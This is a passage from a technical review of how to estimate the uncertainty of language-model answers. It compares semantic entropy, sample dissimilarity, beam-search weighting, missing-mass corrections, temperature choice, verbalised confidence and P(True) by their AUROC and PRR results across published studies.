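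They also tested whether weighting votes by likelihood improves on plain counting. Weighting by length-normalised likelihood gave 74.1%, almost the same as counting, because the model gave its sampled solutions similar normalised likelihoods. Weighting by raw likelihood gave only 59.9%. These figures measure how well each method chooses an answer, not how well it ranks errors, but they are consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' finding that counts work nearly as well as likelihoods.

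### Agreement with the returned answer

Unlike entropy and self-consistency, dissimilarity depends on the returned answer y*. It is the average distance between that answer and the samples:

D(y*) = (1/N) Σ [1 − s(yᵢ, y*)]

The similarity s runs from 0 to 1. If s comes from a yes-or-no test of whether two outputs mean the same thing, the dissimilarity is 0.2 when the system returns "Paris" and 0.8 when it returns "Lyon". Averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of samples gives a score for the prompt rather than for the returned output. Here that score is 0.32, which is the Brier entropy term from the previous section applied to meanings.

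Lin and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. It needs no model, but it ignores word order and handles negation badly. "Paris" and "It's Paris" have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.5, which raises the dissimilarity of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.3, while "It's Paris" and "It's not Paris" have a similarity of 0.67 despite contradicting each other. Another measure is the probability that one answer entails the other, estimated by a model such as DeBERTa. This can capture partial matches, such as "Olympia" and "Greece", which a model might give when asked which city had Zeus as its patron. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the formula that turned similarities into a score.

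### Why one likelihood can mislead

The main argument for sampling is that when a meaning has many wordings, the likelihood of a single string understates the model's confidence in that meaning. The gap grows with answer length, since a full sentence can express a simple fact in hundreds of ways, each with a tiny probability. Reasoning widens the gap further, because many different derivations can lead to the same numerical answer.

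Splitting an answer's probability among equivalent wordings harms the ranking only if the effect varies between prompts. If every answer had k equally likely wordings, each negative log-likelihood would rise by log k and the order would stay the same. Suppose instead that a model answers one prompt with a wrong date with probability 0.5, always in the same format, and another with a right explanation with probability 0.9, divided equally among nine wordings. The sequence likelihoods are 0.5 for the date and 0.1 for each wording of the explanation, so the right answer is ranked as less certain. Summing over the wordings raises the explanation's probability to 0.9 and corrects the order.

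Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question asking which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. Llama 2 Chat 70B consistently answered "industrial", but in differently worded sentences. Entropy over strings classified the answer as unreliable, while semantic entropy did not. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over strings. Both scores used the same samples, so the difference is evidence for grouping answers by meaning, but not for using ten samples instead of one greedy output.

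### What the samples must provide

Sampling can expose an error only if the samples differ when the model is likely to be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked this with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, drawing ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the answers had 3.89 different meanings on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA the difference was much smaller, 1.77 against 1.27. Using the number of meanings as the uncertainty score gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

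Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It does not help with errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured an AUROC of just 0.58. The test used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, so more varied sampling might have done somewhat better. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same problem in small models on hard science questions. If the most probable answer is wrong, extra samples strengthen the wrong majority.

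When samples disagree with a confident answer, they may have been drawn under different conditions. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrongly answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability of 0.999, three or more of five draws would give other letters only about once in a hundred million attempts. The samples therefore probably came from a different distribution, for example one with a higher temperature or another prompt. The case suggests that changing the conditions can reveal instability, but not that repeated draws from one distribution contain information its probabilities lack.

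Choosing a sampling temperature means balancing variety against quality. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details.

The test of sameness can fail by splitting one meaning into two groups or by merging two meanings into one. In the example, splitting "It's Paris" from "Paris" would raise the semantic entropy to 0.95, and merging "Lyon" with them would lower it to zero. If ten samples agree, wrongly separating one of them raises the score from 0 to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where their method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" as the launch date of a television service, and so flagged a correct answer.

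On short answers, the common tests of whether two outputs mean the same thing are fairly accurate. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that DeBERTa's judgments were correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 instead because it agreed well with human raters. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for language-model judges on short factual questions, where the most common mistake is to put wordy refusals in separate groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes such judges as more flexible than entailment models. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explores an option that needs less computation, which is to group answers by the distance between their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning. For function calls, a parser can compare the contents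 directly.

These scores also depend on how the test defines agreement. Lin and colleagues sampled ten answers to a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The answers included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of them contradicted one another, so a similarity measure based on the absence of contradiction indicated low uncertainty. A measure based on entailment correctly indicated high uncertainty.

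Finally, these scores require enough samples to find the alternatives. If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.2, ten samples miss it about 11% of the time, and the estimated entropy over meanings is then zero. McCabe and colleagues confirm that discrete semantic entropy is usually too low at ten samples because some meanings never appear.

### When every answer forms its own group

Long answers tend to fail the entailment test even when they agree on the main point. If ten sampled sentences all name Paris as the capital but each adds a different detail about the city, no sentence entails another. The algorithm puts each one in its own group, and discrete semantic entropy reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, the same score that ten sentences naming ten different cities would get. If this happens on every prompt, the score is constant and its AUROC is 0.5. The version with token probabilities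 still varies, but with one string per group it reduces to an entropy over strings.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found signs of this in fairly short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the rank correlation between answer length and the number of groups was 0.83. Across five question sets, the model's answers averaged 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B.

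Their remedy, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), does away with groups and uses the similarity f between every pair of answers:

SNNE = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

For each answer, the inner sum adds up its similarities to all the answers, itself included. The exponential gives close matches more weight than distant ones, so an odd answer has little influence on the others, and τ controls the strength of this effect. A more negative SNNE means more certainty. For example, with τ = 1, if any two of the ten sentences about Paris have a similarity of 0.5 and any two of the sentences about different cities have a similarity of 0, SNNE is −2.87 for Paris and −2.46 for the different cities. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 in both cases.

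Discrete semantic entropy is the special case of this formula where f makes each answer in the same group add 1/N to the inner sum and every other answer add nothing. The inner sum is then the group's share of the samples. In the original example, eight answers contribute −log 0.8 and two contribute −log 0.2, so the average is again 0.50. A weighted version replaces the outer 1/N with each answer's rescaled likelihood, and likewise has ordinary semantic entropy as a special case.

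Nguyen and colleagues found that SNNE had a higher average AUROC than the existing scores they tested on five question sets with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini. On SQuAD, its lead over semantic entropy was largest where there were many groups, which fits their explanation. SNNE also had a higher PRR on two summarisation and two translation tasks. Average word overlap between samples did poorly on questions but came second among the text-only scores on the summarisation and translation tasks, so very long outputs may not need a sophisticated measure of similarity.

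The advantage did not hold in a later comparison. McCabe and colleagues, who were testing their own scores, ranked SNNE sixth of ten methods on sentence-length answers from five models. They also object that users of SNNE must choose a similarity measure and a value for τ, and that its output is harder to interpret than an entropy. Nguyen and colleagues did not test multi-sentence answers, and they expect code and mathematical expressions to need their own similarity measures.

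Farquhar and colleagues score whole paragraphs one claim at a time, which avoids comparing long texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The claim's uncertainty was the average discrete semantic entropy over its questions. This predicted false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but the 21 biographies required at least 450 extra answers, in addition to extracting the claims and writing the questions.

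## How much error a small number of samples brings

A score computed from five or ten samples is an estimate that varies from one set of samples to the next. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2, and the system returns "Paris". The true dissimilarity of "Paris" is 0.2, but an estimate from ten samples equals 0.2 in only 30% of runs. It is 0 in 11% of runs and 0.4 or more in 12%.

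This noise can put prompts in the wrong order. If a second prompt has a true dissimilarity of 0.4, the estimates from ten samples per prompt are in the wrong order 11% of the time and tied another 12%. With five samples, these figures rise to 14% and 21%. G-NLL has no such noise, because greedy decoding returns the same output every time.

### Two bounds on the number of samples

Aichberger and colleagues prove bounds on how many samples it takes to estimate predictive entropy and min-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the most probable output. The bounds are simplest when the samples come from the model's own distribution.

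The natural estimate of the min-entropy is the lowest negative log-likelihood among N samples. It is accurate to within ε if at least one sample is near-maximal, meaning that its log-likelihood is within ε of the highest possible. If all near-maximal outputs together have probability P, then N samples miss every one of them with probability (1 − P)^N. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

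N ≥ (1/P) log(1/δ).

If near-maximal outputs hold half the probability, six samples find one with 95% confidence. (The exact calculation gives five, because the formula rounds in the safe direction.)

For predictive entropy, the theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values can stray from its expected value. If all log-likelihoods lie between a and b, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ when

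N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × log(2/δ).

If log-likelihoods span 20 nats, guaranteeing an error below 1 nat with 95% confidence requires about 740 samples. Ten samples guarantee only an error below 8.6 nats, which is too large to be useful in practice.

The figure of 740 is a worst case, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the log-likelihoods, not how they are spread within it. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, about 35 samples usually keep the error below 1 nat. The figure of six depends on a favourable assumption about how much probability the near-maximal outputs hold. When a sentence has thousands of possible wordings, these outputs may hold only 1%, and the bound rises to 300 samples. The bound also covers only the best of N random samples, not the greedy decoding that G-NLL uses.

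A quantity that is easy to estimate may not predict errors. One output is enough to measure an answer's length exactly, but that does not make length a good uncertainty score. Conversely, an error of 1 nat in the entropy estimate matters little if entropy typically differs by 5 nats between right and wrong answers.

Aichberger and colleagues also estimated predictive entropy in the small artificial distributions on which they tested greedy decoding. Across 2,000 such distributions, the estimates varied substantially even with several samples, and they varied more with larger vocabularies and longer outputs. Low-temperature sampling, by contrast, found the most probable output within a few attempts. The effect of temperature on the entropy estimates is unclear, because a lower temperature increases their variance according to the paper's text but reduces it according to a figure caption. The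 experiment measures estimation error on outputs of at most four tokens, so it cannot establish which quantity better detects wrong answers.

### Duplicates in short answers

When answers are short, many samples repeat earlier ones. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When the greedy answer had two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples were repeats. When it had eight or more, about 17% were.

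Repeated answers are useful to a method that sees only the text, because it can estimate an answer's probability only from how often that answer appears. When token probabilities are available, repeats mostly waste compute, since the first copy of an output already comes with its exact probability. In one example, ten samples contained only five different answers. "Breast cancer" came up three times, although the model gave it a probability of 0.089, while "tuberculosis", with a probability of 0.15, never came up.

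Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace the random samples with M different outputs b₁, …, b_M from beam search and weight each one by its probability. The dissimilarity of the returned answer y* becomes

D(y*) = Σ wᵢ [1 − s(bᵢ, y*)], where wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σ p(bⱼ | x).

This estimate is the same on every run, but it ignores all outputs outside the beam. To find out when that is a good trade, let m be the total probability of the beam outputs, and let d_in and d_out be the average dissimilarity inside and outside the beam. The true dissimilarity is m × d_in + (1 − m) × d_out. Beam search returns d_in, so its error is (1 − m) |d_in − d_out|. Random sampling is right on average and has a typical error of σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity of a single sample. Beam search is therefore more accurate when

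(1 − m) |d_in − d_out| < σ/√M.

Nobody can compute d_out, because there are too many outputs outside the beam. But dissimilarities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between d_in and d_out is at most 1 and σ is at most 1/2. Inserting these limits gives the simpler condition in the paper,

m > 1 − 1/(2√M),

which is 0.842 for M = 10.

This condition is not quite sufficient for every distribution, though Fadeeva and colleagues present it that way, because they insert the largest possible σ where a guarantee would need the smallest. Suppose ten beam outputs have a total probability of 0.85 and all match the returned answer, while every other output differs from it. The true dissimilarity is 0.15, but the beam search estimate is 0. Its error of 0.15 is larger than the typical error of ten random samples, which is 0.11. The variance σ² is always at least m(1 − m)(d_in − d_out)², and using this lower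 limit gives a condition that holds in general, m > M/(M + 1), or 0.909 for ten beams.

In the TriviaQA test, 22.7% of questions met the 0.842 threshold. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the share fell from 40.9% for the shortest answers, which were about two tokens long, to 2.2% for the longest. Beam search can still be more accurate below the threshold if the outputs it leaves out resemble the ones it finds. The theorem therefore settles the question in few cases, and the experiments matter more.

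### Beam search against random samples

Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six sets of short questions, two of them multiple-choice. They scored the greedy answer with ten random samples or ten beams. The table gives the PRR averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity, random samples | Dissimilarity, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
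| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.449 |

Beam search improved the dissimilarity score for every model, by 0.03 on average. It helped most with very short answers, and the benefit became negligible at about seven tokens, where duplicates are less common. The beam version stopped improving at around five outputs on TriviaQA and at two on a multiple-choice set. Ten beams take about as much computation as ten samples, so the score adds no computation only in systems that already use beam search to produce their answers.

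Sequence likelihood did slightly better than semantic entropy on average, but random-sample dissimilarity beat sequence likelihood for five of the six models. The size of that lead varied widely by task. With the base version of Gemma, dissimilarity led by 0.10 on TriviaQA and by 0.35 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.545 and 0.548. Answer length explains much of the HotpotQA gap, since dividing the negative log-likelihood by length raised the single-sample PRR from 0.274 to 0.527.

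Changing the similarity model also affected results more than switching from random samples to beam search. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with another similarity model on Gemma base, the average PRR of random-sample dissimilarity fell from 0.630 to 0.567, a bigger change than beam search made for any model in the table.

### Why entropy from counts is too low

Besides being noisy, discrete semantic entropy is too low on average. For "Paris" and "Lyon", the true entropy is 0.50, but estimates from ten samples average 0.44. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains why. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of distributions has an entropy at least as high as the average of their separate entropies. Over many runs, the observed frequencies average out to the true probabilities, so the estimated entropies cannot average more than the true entropy. With r possible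 meanings and n samples, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats when n is large. For two meanings and ten samples, this gives 0.05, close to the actual 0.06.

A bias that was equal for all prompts would leave their ranking unchanged. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) argues that the bias is roughly constant when every method compared uses the same number of samples. That is reasonable for comparing how varied the outputs of different generation methods are, which is the paper's purpose, but less convincing for ranking prompts, because the number of possible meanings varies between prompts.

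Suppose a model divides its answers equally between two meanings on one prompt. On another, it gives one meaning a probability of 0.85 and fifteen others 0.01 each. The true entropies are 0.69 and 0.83, but estimates from ten samples average 0.64 and 0.47, which reverses the order. A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better, however. The reversed order may be the better one here, because the model's top answer to the second prompt has a much higher probability.

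### Estimating the answers that samples missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when a survey misses rare species, and their corrections for this also work for the meanings of sampled answers. The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all meanings that haven't been sampled, as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once and n is the number of samples. If ten samples give "Paris" eight times and "Lyon" and "Rome" once each, the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 0.2.

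The Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure to correct the entropy. It first multiplies each observed share by one minus the missing mass, giving 0.64, 0.08 and 0.08 in the example. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability appears in the sample at all:

H = −Σ q log q / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Here q is the reduced share. A meaning with q = 0.08 has a 57% chance of appearing in ten samples, so its contribution to the entropy nearly doubles to make up for similarly rare meanings that did not appear. The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.00.

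The correction has its own sampling error. *SENECA* (2026) notes that the bias of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1/n, but its worst-case mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n. With ten samples, the worst-case root-mean-square error is therefore at least about 0.25, for a quantity between 0 and 1. The estimate is also unreliable at the extremes. If no meaning appears exactly once, the estimated missing mass is zero, however few samples there are. If all ten samples have different meanings, the estimate is 1, and the correction reduces every share to zero.

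McCabe and colleagues address these extremes by estimating the total number of meanings in two ways and taking the larger estimate. One is the Good–Turing estimate, and the other is a continuous count based on how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. When every sample has a different meaning, they use only the continuous count. They tested the resulting entropy on five models and four sets of questions, using semantic entropy from 100 samples to approximate the true value. At ten samples, their version had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the average error across models was 1.79 for plain discrete semantic entropy, 1.08 for Chao–Shen and 0.77 for their version. Ordinary semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, was too low by about the same amount as the version based on counts, so using token probabilities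 did not remove the bias.

The gains in detecting wrong answers were less consistent. McCabe and colleagues ranked the methods by head-to-head comparisons of AUROC. Their corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of the other versions of semantic entropy. Chao–Shen stayed in the lowest group with the uncorrected score, even though Chao–Shen had the smaller estimation error. Their estimate of the number of meanings, which involves no entropy calculation, ranked above the corrected entropy. Corrections can also overshoot. On three questions, Gemma 3 12B by chance gave a very rare second meaning within the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was more than ten times too high. The comparison did not include the sequence likelihood of a single output, so it does not show whether a corrected score is worth the extra samples.

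*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) later introduced a method that also combines a Good–Turing estimate with one based on similarities between answers, but shifts gradually between them depending on how much of the distribution the samples seem to cover. The method helped most with the fewest samples, where the bias is greatest.

### The probability of unobserved answers

When token probabilities are available, the missing mass doesn't have to be estimated from counts. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled, subtracts the sum from 1, and uses the remainder as an uncertainty score.

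The calculation has to include the probability of the token that ends an output. In their example, a model is asked where the Sistine Chapel is. It starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answers "vatican" and "vatican city" therefore have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.2 unobserved. Without the end token, "vatican" would count as 0.8, and the two answers would add up to 1.12.

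On 500 TriviaQA questions with Falcon 40B, this score had an AUROC similar to length-normalised predictive entropy, and it did about as well with one sample as with more. With one sample, the score is 1 minus the output's likelihood, which gives the same ranking as negative log-likelihood, so the result is also evidence for single-sample methods. A version that normalised by length and left out the end token did worst, and its AUROC fell sharply as the number of samples grew.

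Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out that the unobserved probability does not measure uncertainty among the answers already sampled. If two contradictory answers have a probability of 0.5 each, the score drops to zero once both have appeared, even though the model is as uncertain as it can be between the two. They propose combining the score with entropy but have not yet tested a combination.

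### Choosing a temperature

The temperature that best balances variety against quality differs between models and datasets. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with five samples per question. For Falcon 40B, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems. For the smaller Falcon 7B Instruct, it worked best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

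Fadeeva and colleagues found similar variation when they sampled at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and reweighted the samples to match the model's own distribution. The best temperature for dissimilarity was different in each of four combinations of model and dataset: 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Each test used only 500 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a poor choice of temperature could lower PRR considerably. With Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, PRR fell from 0.451 at 0.7 to 0.304 at 1.7.

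To avoid tuning, Cecere and colleagues draw each of the five samples at a different temperature, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0. They compared this with the best single temperature for each model and dataset, chosen with hindsight on the test questions. The mixture fell short of that ideal by 3.77% on average. A temperature chosen for its average performance on other models and datasets fell short by 5.34%, and a random one by 5.85%. The ideal is somewhat too generous, because the best of several noisy results partly reflects luck. Mixing temperatures therefore seems a sensible default when there are no labelled questions for tuning, although the samples no longer estimate the entropy of any one distribution. (Ye and colleagues tested temperature and sample count separately for function calls.)

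### Steering samples towards new meanings

Temperature raises variety indiscriminately, so it can produce new wordings instead of new answers. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (2025), instead discourage the model from repeating a meaning. At each step, they lower the log-probability of every candidate token by

λ × max E(y, s),

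where y is the unfinished output with that token added, E measures how strongly y and an earlier sample s entail each other, and the maximum is over all the earlier samples. The strength λ adapts during sampling, since too small a value leaves duplicates and too large a value produces incoherent text. Ordinary entailment models expect complete sentences, so Park and Cho fine-tune 0.3% of DeBERTa's parameters to make it handle unfinished ones.

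Suppose the first sample is "Paris", and E is 1 for another "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon". With λ = 1.5, the penalty reduces the probability of drawing "Paris" again from 80% to 47%. The chance that the next nine samples all miss "Lyon" falls from 13% to about 0.1%.

Steered samples over-represent rare meanings, so each one needs a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Here the weights are 1.70 for a steered "Paris" and 0.38 for the first "Lyon". Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, which can undo part of the gain. Park and Cho try to reduce this noise with a control variate, here a correction based on the outputs' log-probabilities. But the correction in their printed formula is always zero, because it subtracts a weighted average from itself. It could help only if the subtracted average came from other data.

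On four sets of questions, Park and Cho's method matched or beat the alternatives and found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples. It needs considerably more computation because the entailment model has to compare candidate tokens with all earlier samples at every step, even if the method considers only the most probable candidates. Diverse wording alone seems to be a poor substitute for diversity of meaning. In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, diverse beam search, which penalises groups of beams for choosing the same tokens, generally did worse than ordinary beam search.

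## Asking the model how confident it is

Developers can ask the model how confident it is instead of inferring confidence from the answer's token probabilities or from agreement between samples. The model can write its confidence as a number or phrase, which is called verbalised confidence. Developers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to the reply "True", a score called P(True). Both scores need only one answer, so they are alternatives to sequence likelihood as well as to sampling.

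### Verbalised confidence

The simplest prompt asks for the answer and the confidence together. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* gives the example "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)." Other prompts ask for confidence after the model has answered. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a percentage scale and asks "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). In the top-k variant, the model lists k guesses with a probability for each. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) credits both this variant and the basic method to 2023 work by Tian and colleagues.

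*CALIBER* (2026) points out that the meaning of a model's stated confidence depends on when the model is asked. Confidence stated before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated after the answer estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

Verbalised confidence works with any model that returns text and adds only a few tokens. One of its known faults is that models give nearly the same confidence score to most of their answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

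When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, many answers tie. Suppose it states 95% confidence for 95 of 100 right answers and 80 of 100 wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. The 80% value is four times as common among the wrong answers, but most pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie, so the AUROC is only 0.575.

Models also tend to overstate their confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on GSM8K maths problems but answered only 65.1% correctly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in one comparison. The worst failures there occurred when the model stated high confidence even though its token probabilities were spread out.

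Overconfidence alone doesn't change how answers rank, but when right and wrong answers get the same high score, the score can't separate them. Numerical scores seem especially prone to this. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to choose a number, usually the highest on the scale, but in only 14% when it used words.

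The evidence on sensitivity to wording is mixed. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.126 between confidences from a 0-to-100 prompt and those from another format. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), however, gives verbalised confidence an average robustness score of 0.913 when the confidence prompt varies. The two measures aren't directly comparable. Model size may also explain part of the difference, since the second paper found that models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, and the first included models as small as 1.5 billion.

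### P(True)

P(True) avoids most ties because it is a probability rather than a number the model writes. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 2022 paper. A typical prompt shows the model a question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and ends just before "True" or "False" should appear. The software then reads the probability of each word without generating text.

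The simplest version uses the probability of "True" alone. Another, which *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) also tests, divides it by the combined probability of the two words:

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Normalising the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" can change how answers rank. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2 for one answer, and 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The first answer has the higher unnormalised score, but its normalised score is 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the second. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses the normalised score and adds up the probabilities of common spellings, such as "True" with and without a leading space.

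P(True) requires token probabilities and a second pass through the model, whereas sequence likelihood is available once the answer is generated. The extra pass is worthwhile only if P(True) ranks answers better. Phalod tested this on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the AUROC of P(True) and of a score based on the summed log-likelihood of the chosen option.

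| Model | ARC, P(True) | ARC, likelihood | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

P(True) performed best for three models on ARC and for none on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but not a fluent falsehood, though the two datasets differ in too many ways to confirm this. Rewording the prompt to present the task as an audit raised Qwen 1.5B's TruthfulQA score from 0.548 to 0.620.

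The comparison isn't quite even, because P(True) was computed for the options with the highest average log-likelihood, while the likelihood score was computed for those with the highest summed log-likelihood. The likelihood score also rescales the options' probabilities to add up to one, so it uses information about the alternatives that G-NLL doesn't use.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, provide a cleaner test with free-text answers. They used P(True) and sequence likelihood to score the same greedy answers from seven Qwen and Gemma models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. P(True) had the higher AUROC in 5 of the 14 model-dataset combinations. On average, P(True) scored 0.840 on TriviaQA and 0.728 on Natural Questions, while sequence likelihood scored 0.884 and 0.756. Much of the gap came from the two Gemma models. For the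 largest Qwen models, P(True) did about as well as sequence likelihood or better.

In the same experiment, P(True) had a lower (better) Brier score than sequence likelihood in 13 of the 14 combinations. Its values were closer to the actual chance of being right, even where it ranked the answers less well. A developer who only needs a threshold for abstaining would usually have done better with the likelihood. (Ye and colleagues also tested P(True) on function calls.)

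### Stated confidence against likelihood

A 2023 result helped make verbalised confidence popular. As *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* recounts, models trained on human feedback could state confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later comparisons of how well the scores rank answers mostly favour likelihood. These are the AUROCs that *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* measured with Llama 3.2 3B:

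| Task | One stated confidence | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| SQuAD (questions about passages) | 0.573 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.838 |

Combining stated confidences from five samples, giving weight to agreement, raised the GSM8K score to at most 0.775, still below the score for the likelihood of a single output. The scores came from separate runs with somewhat different accuracy, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The test covers only one small model.

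Results with perplexity, the length-normalised score, are more mixed. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B. Perplexity did better than stated confidence on GSM8K (0.694 against 0.636) but worse on Natural Questions (0.520 against 0.613). Self-consistency did better than both, scoring 0.891 on GSM8K and 0.745 on Natural Questions.

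*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results for verbalised confidence, using phrases instead of numbers. The researchers first converted 115 phrases to probabilities using human ratings from psychology. With these probabilities, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of about 0.41 on GSM8K, worse than guessing. They then used answers already marked right or wrong to estimate a probability for each phrase, separately for each model. In GPT-4o's answers to science questions, "very likely" corresponded to a probability of 0.355, while people take it to mean about 0.85.

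With the learned values, phrases had a higher AUROC than G-NLL in all six combinations of model and dataset. The lead ranged from 0.018 for a Qwen model on TriviaQA to 0.195 for DeepSeek-V3.1 on GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with large numbers. But the method learned from 300 labelled questions per dataset, whereas G-NLL used no labels. Learning from labels can reorder the phrases, which can raise the AUROC. The phrases and likelihoods also came from different prompts, so the graded answers differed. The result supports using verbalised confidence when developers have labelled examples, but doesn't show that phrases without learned values are better than likelihoods.

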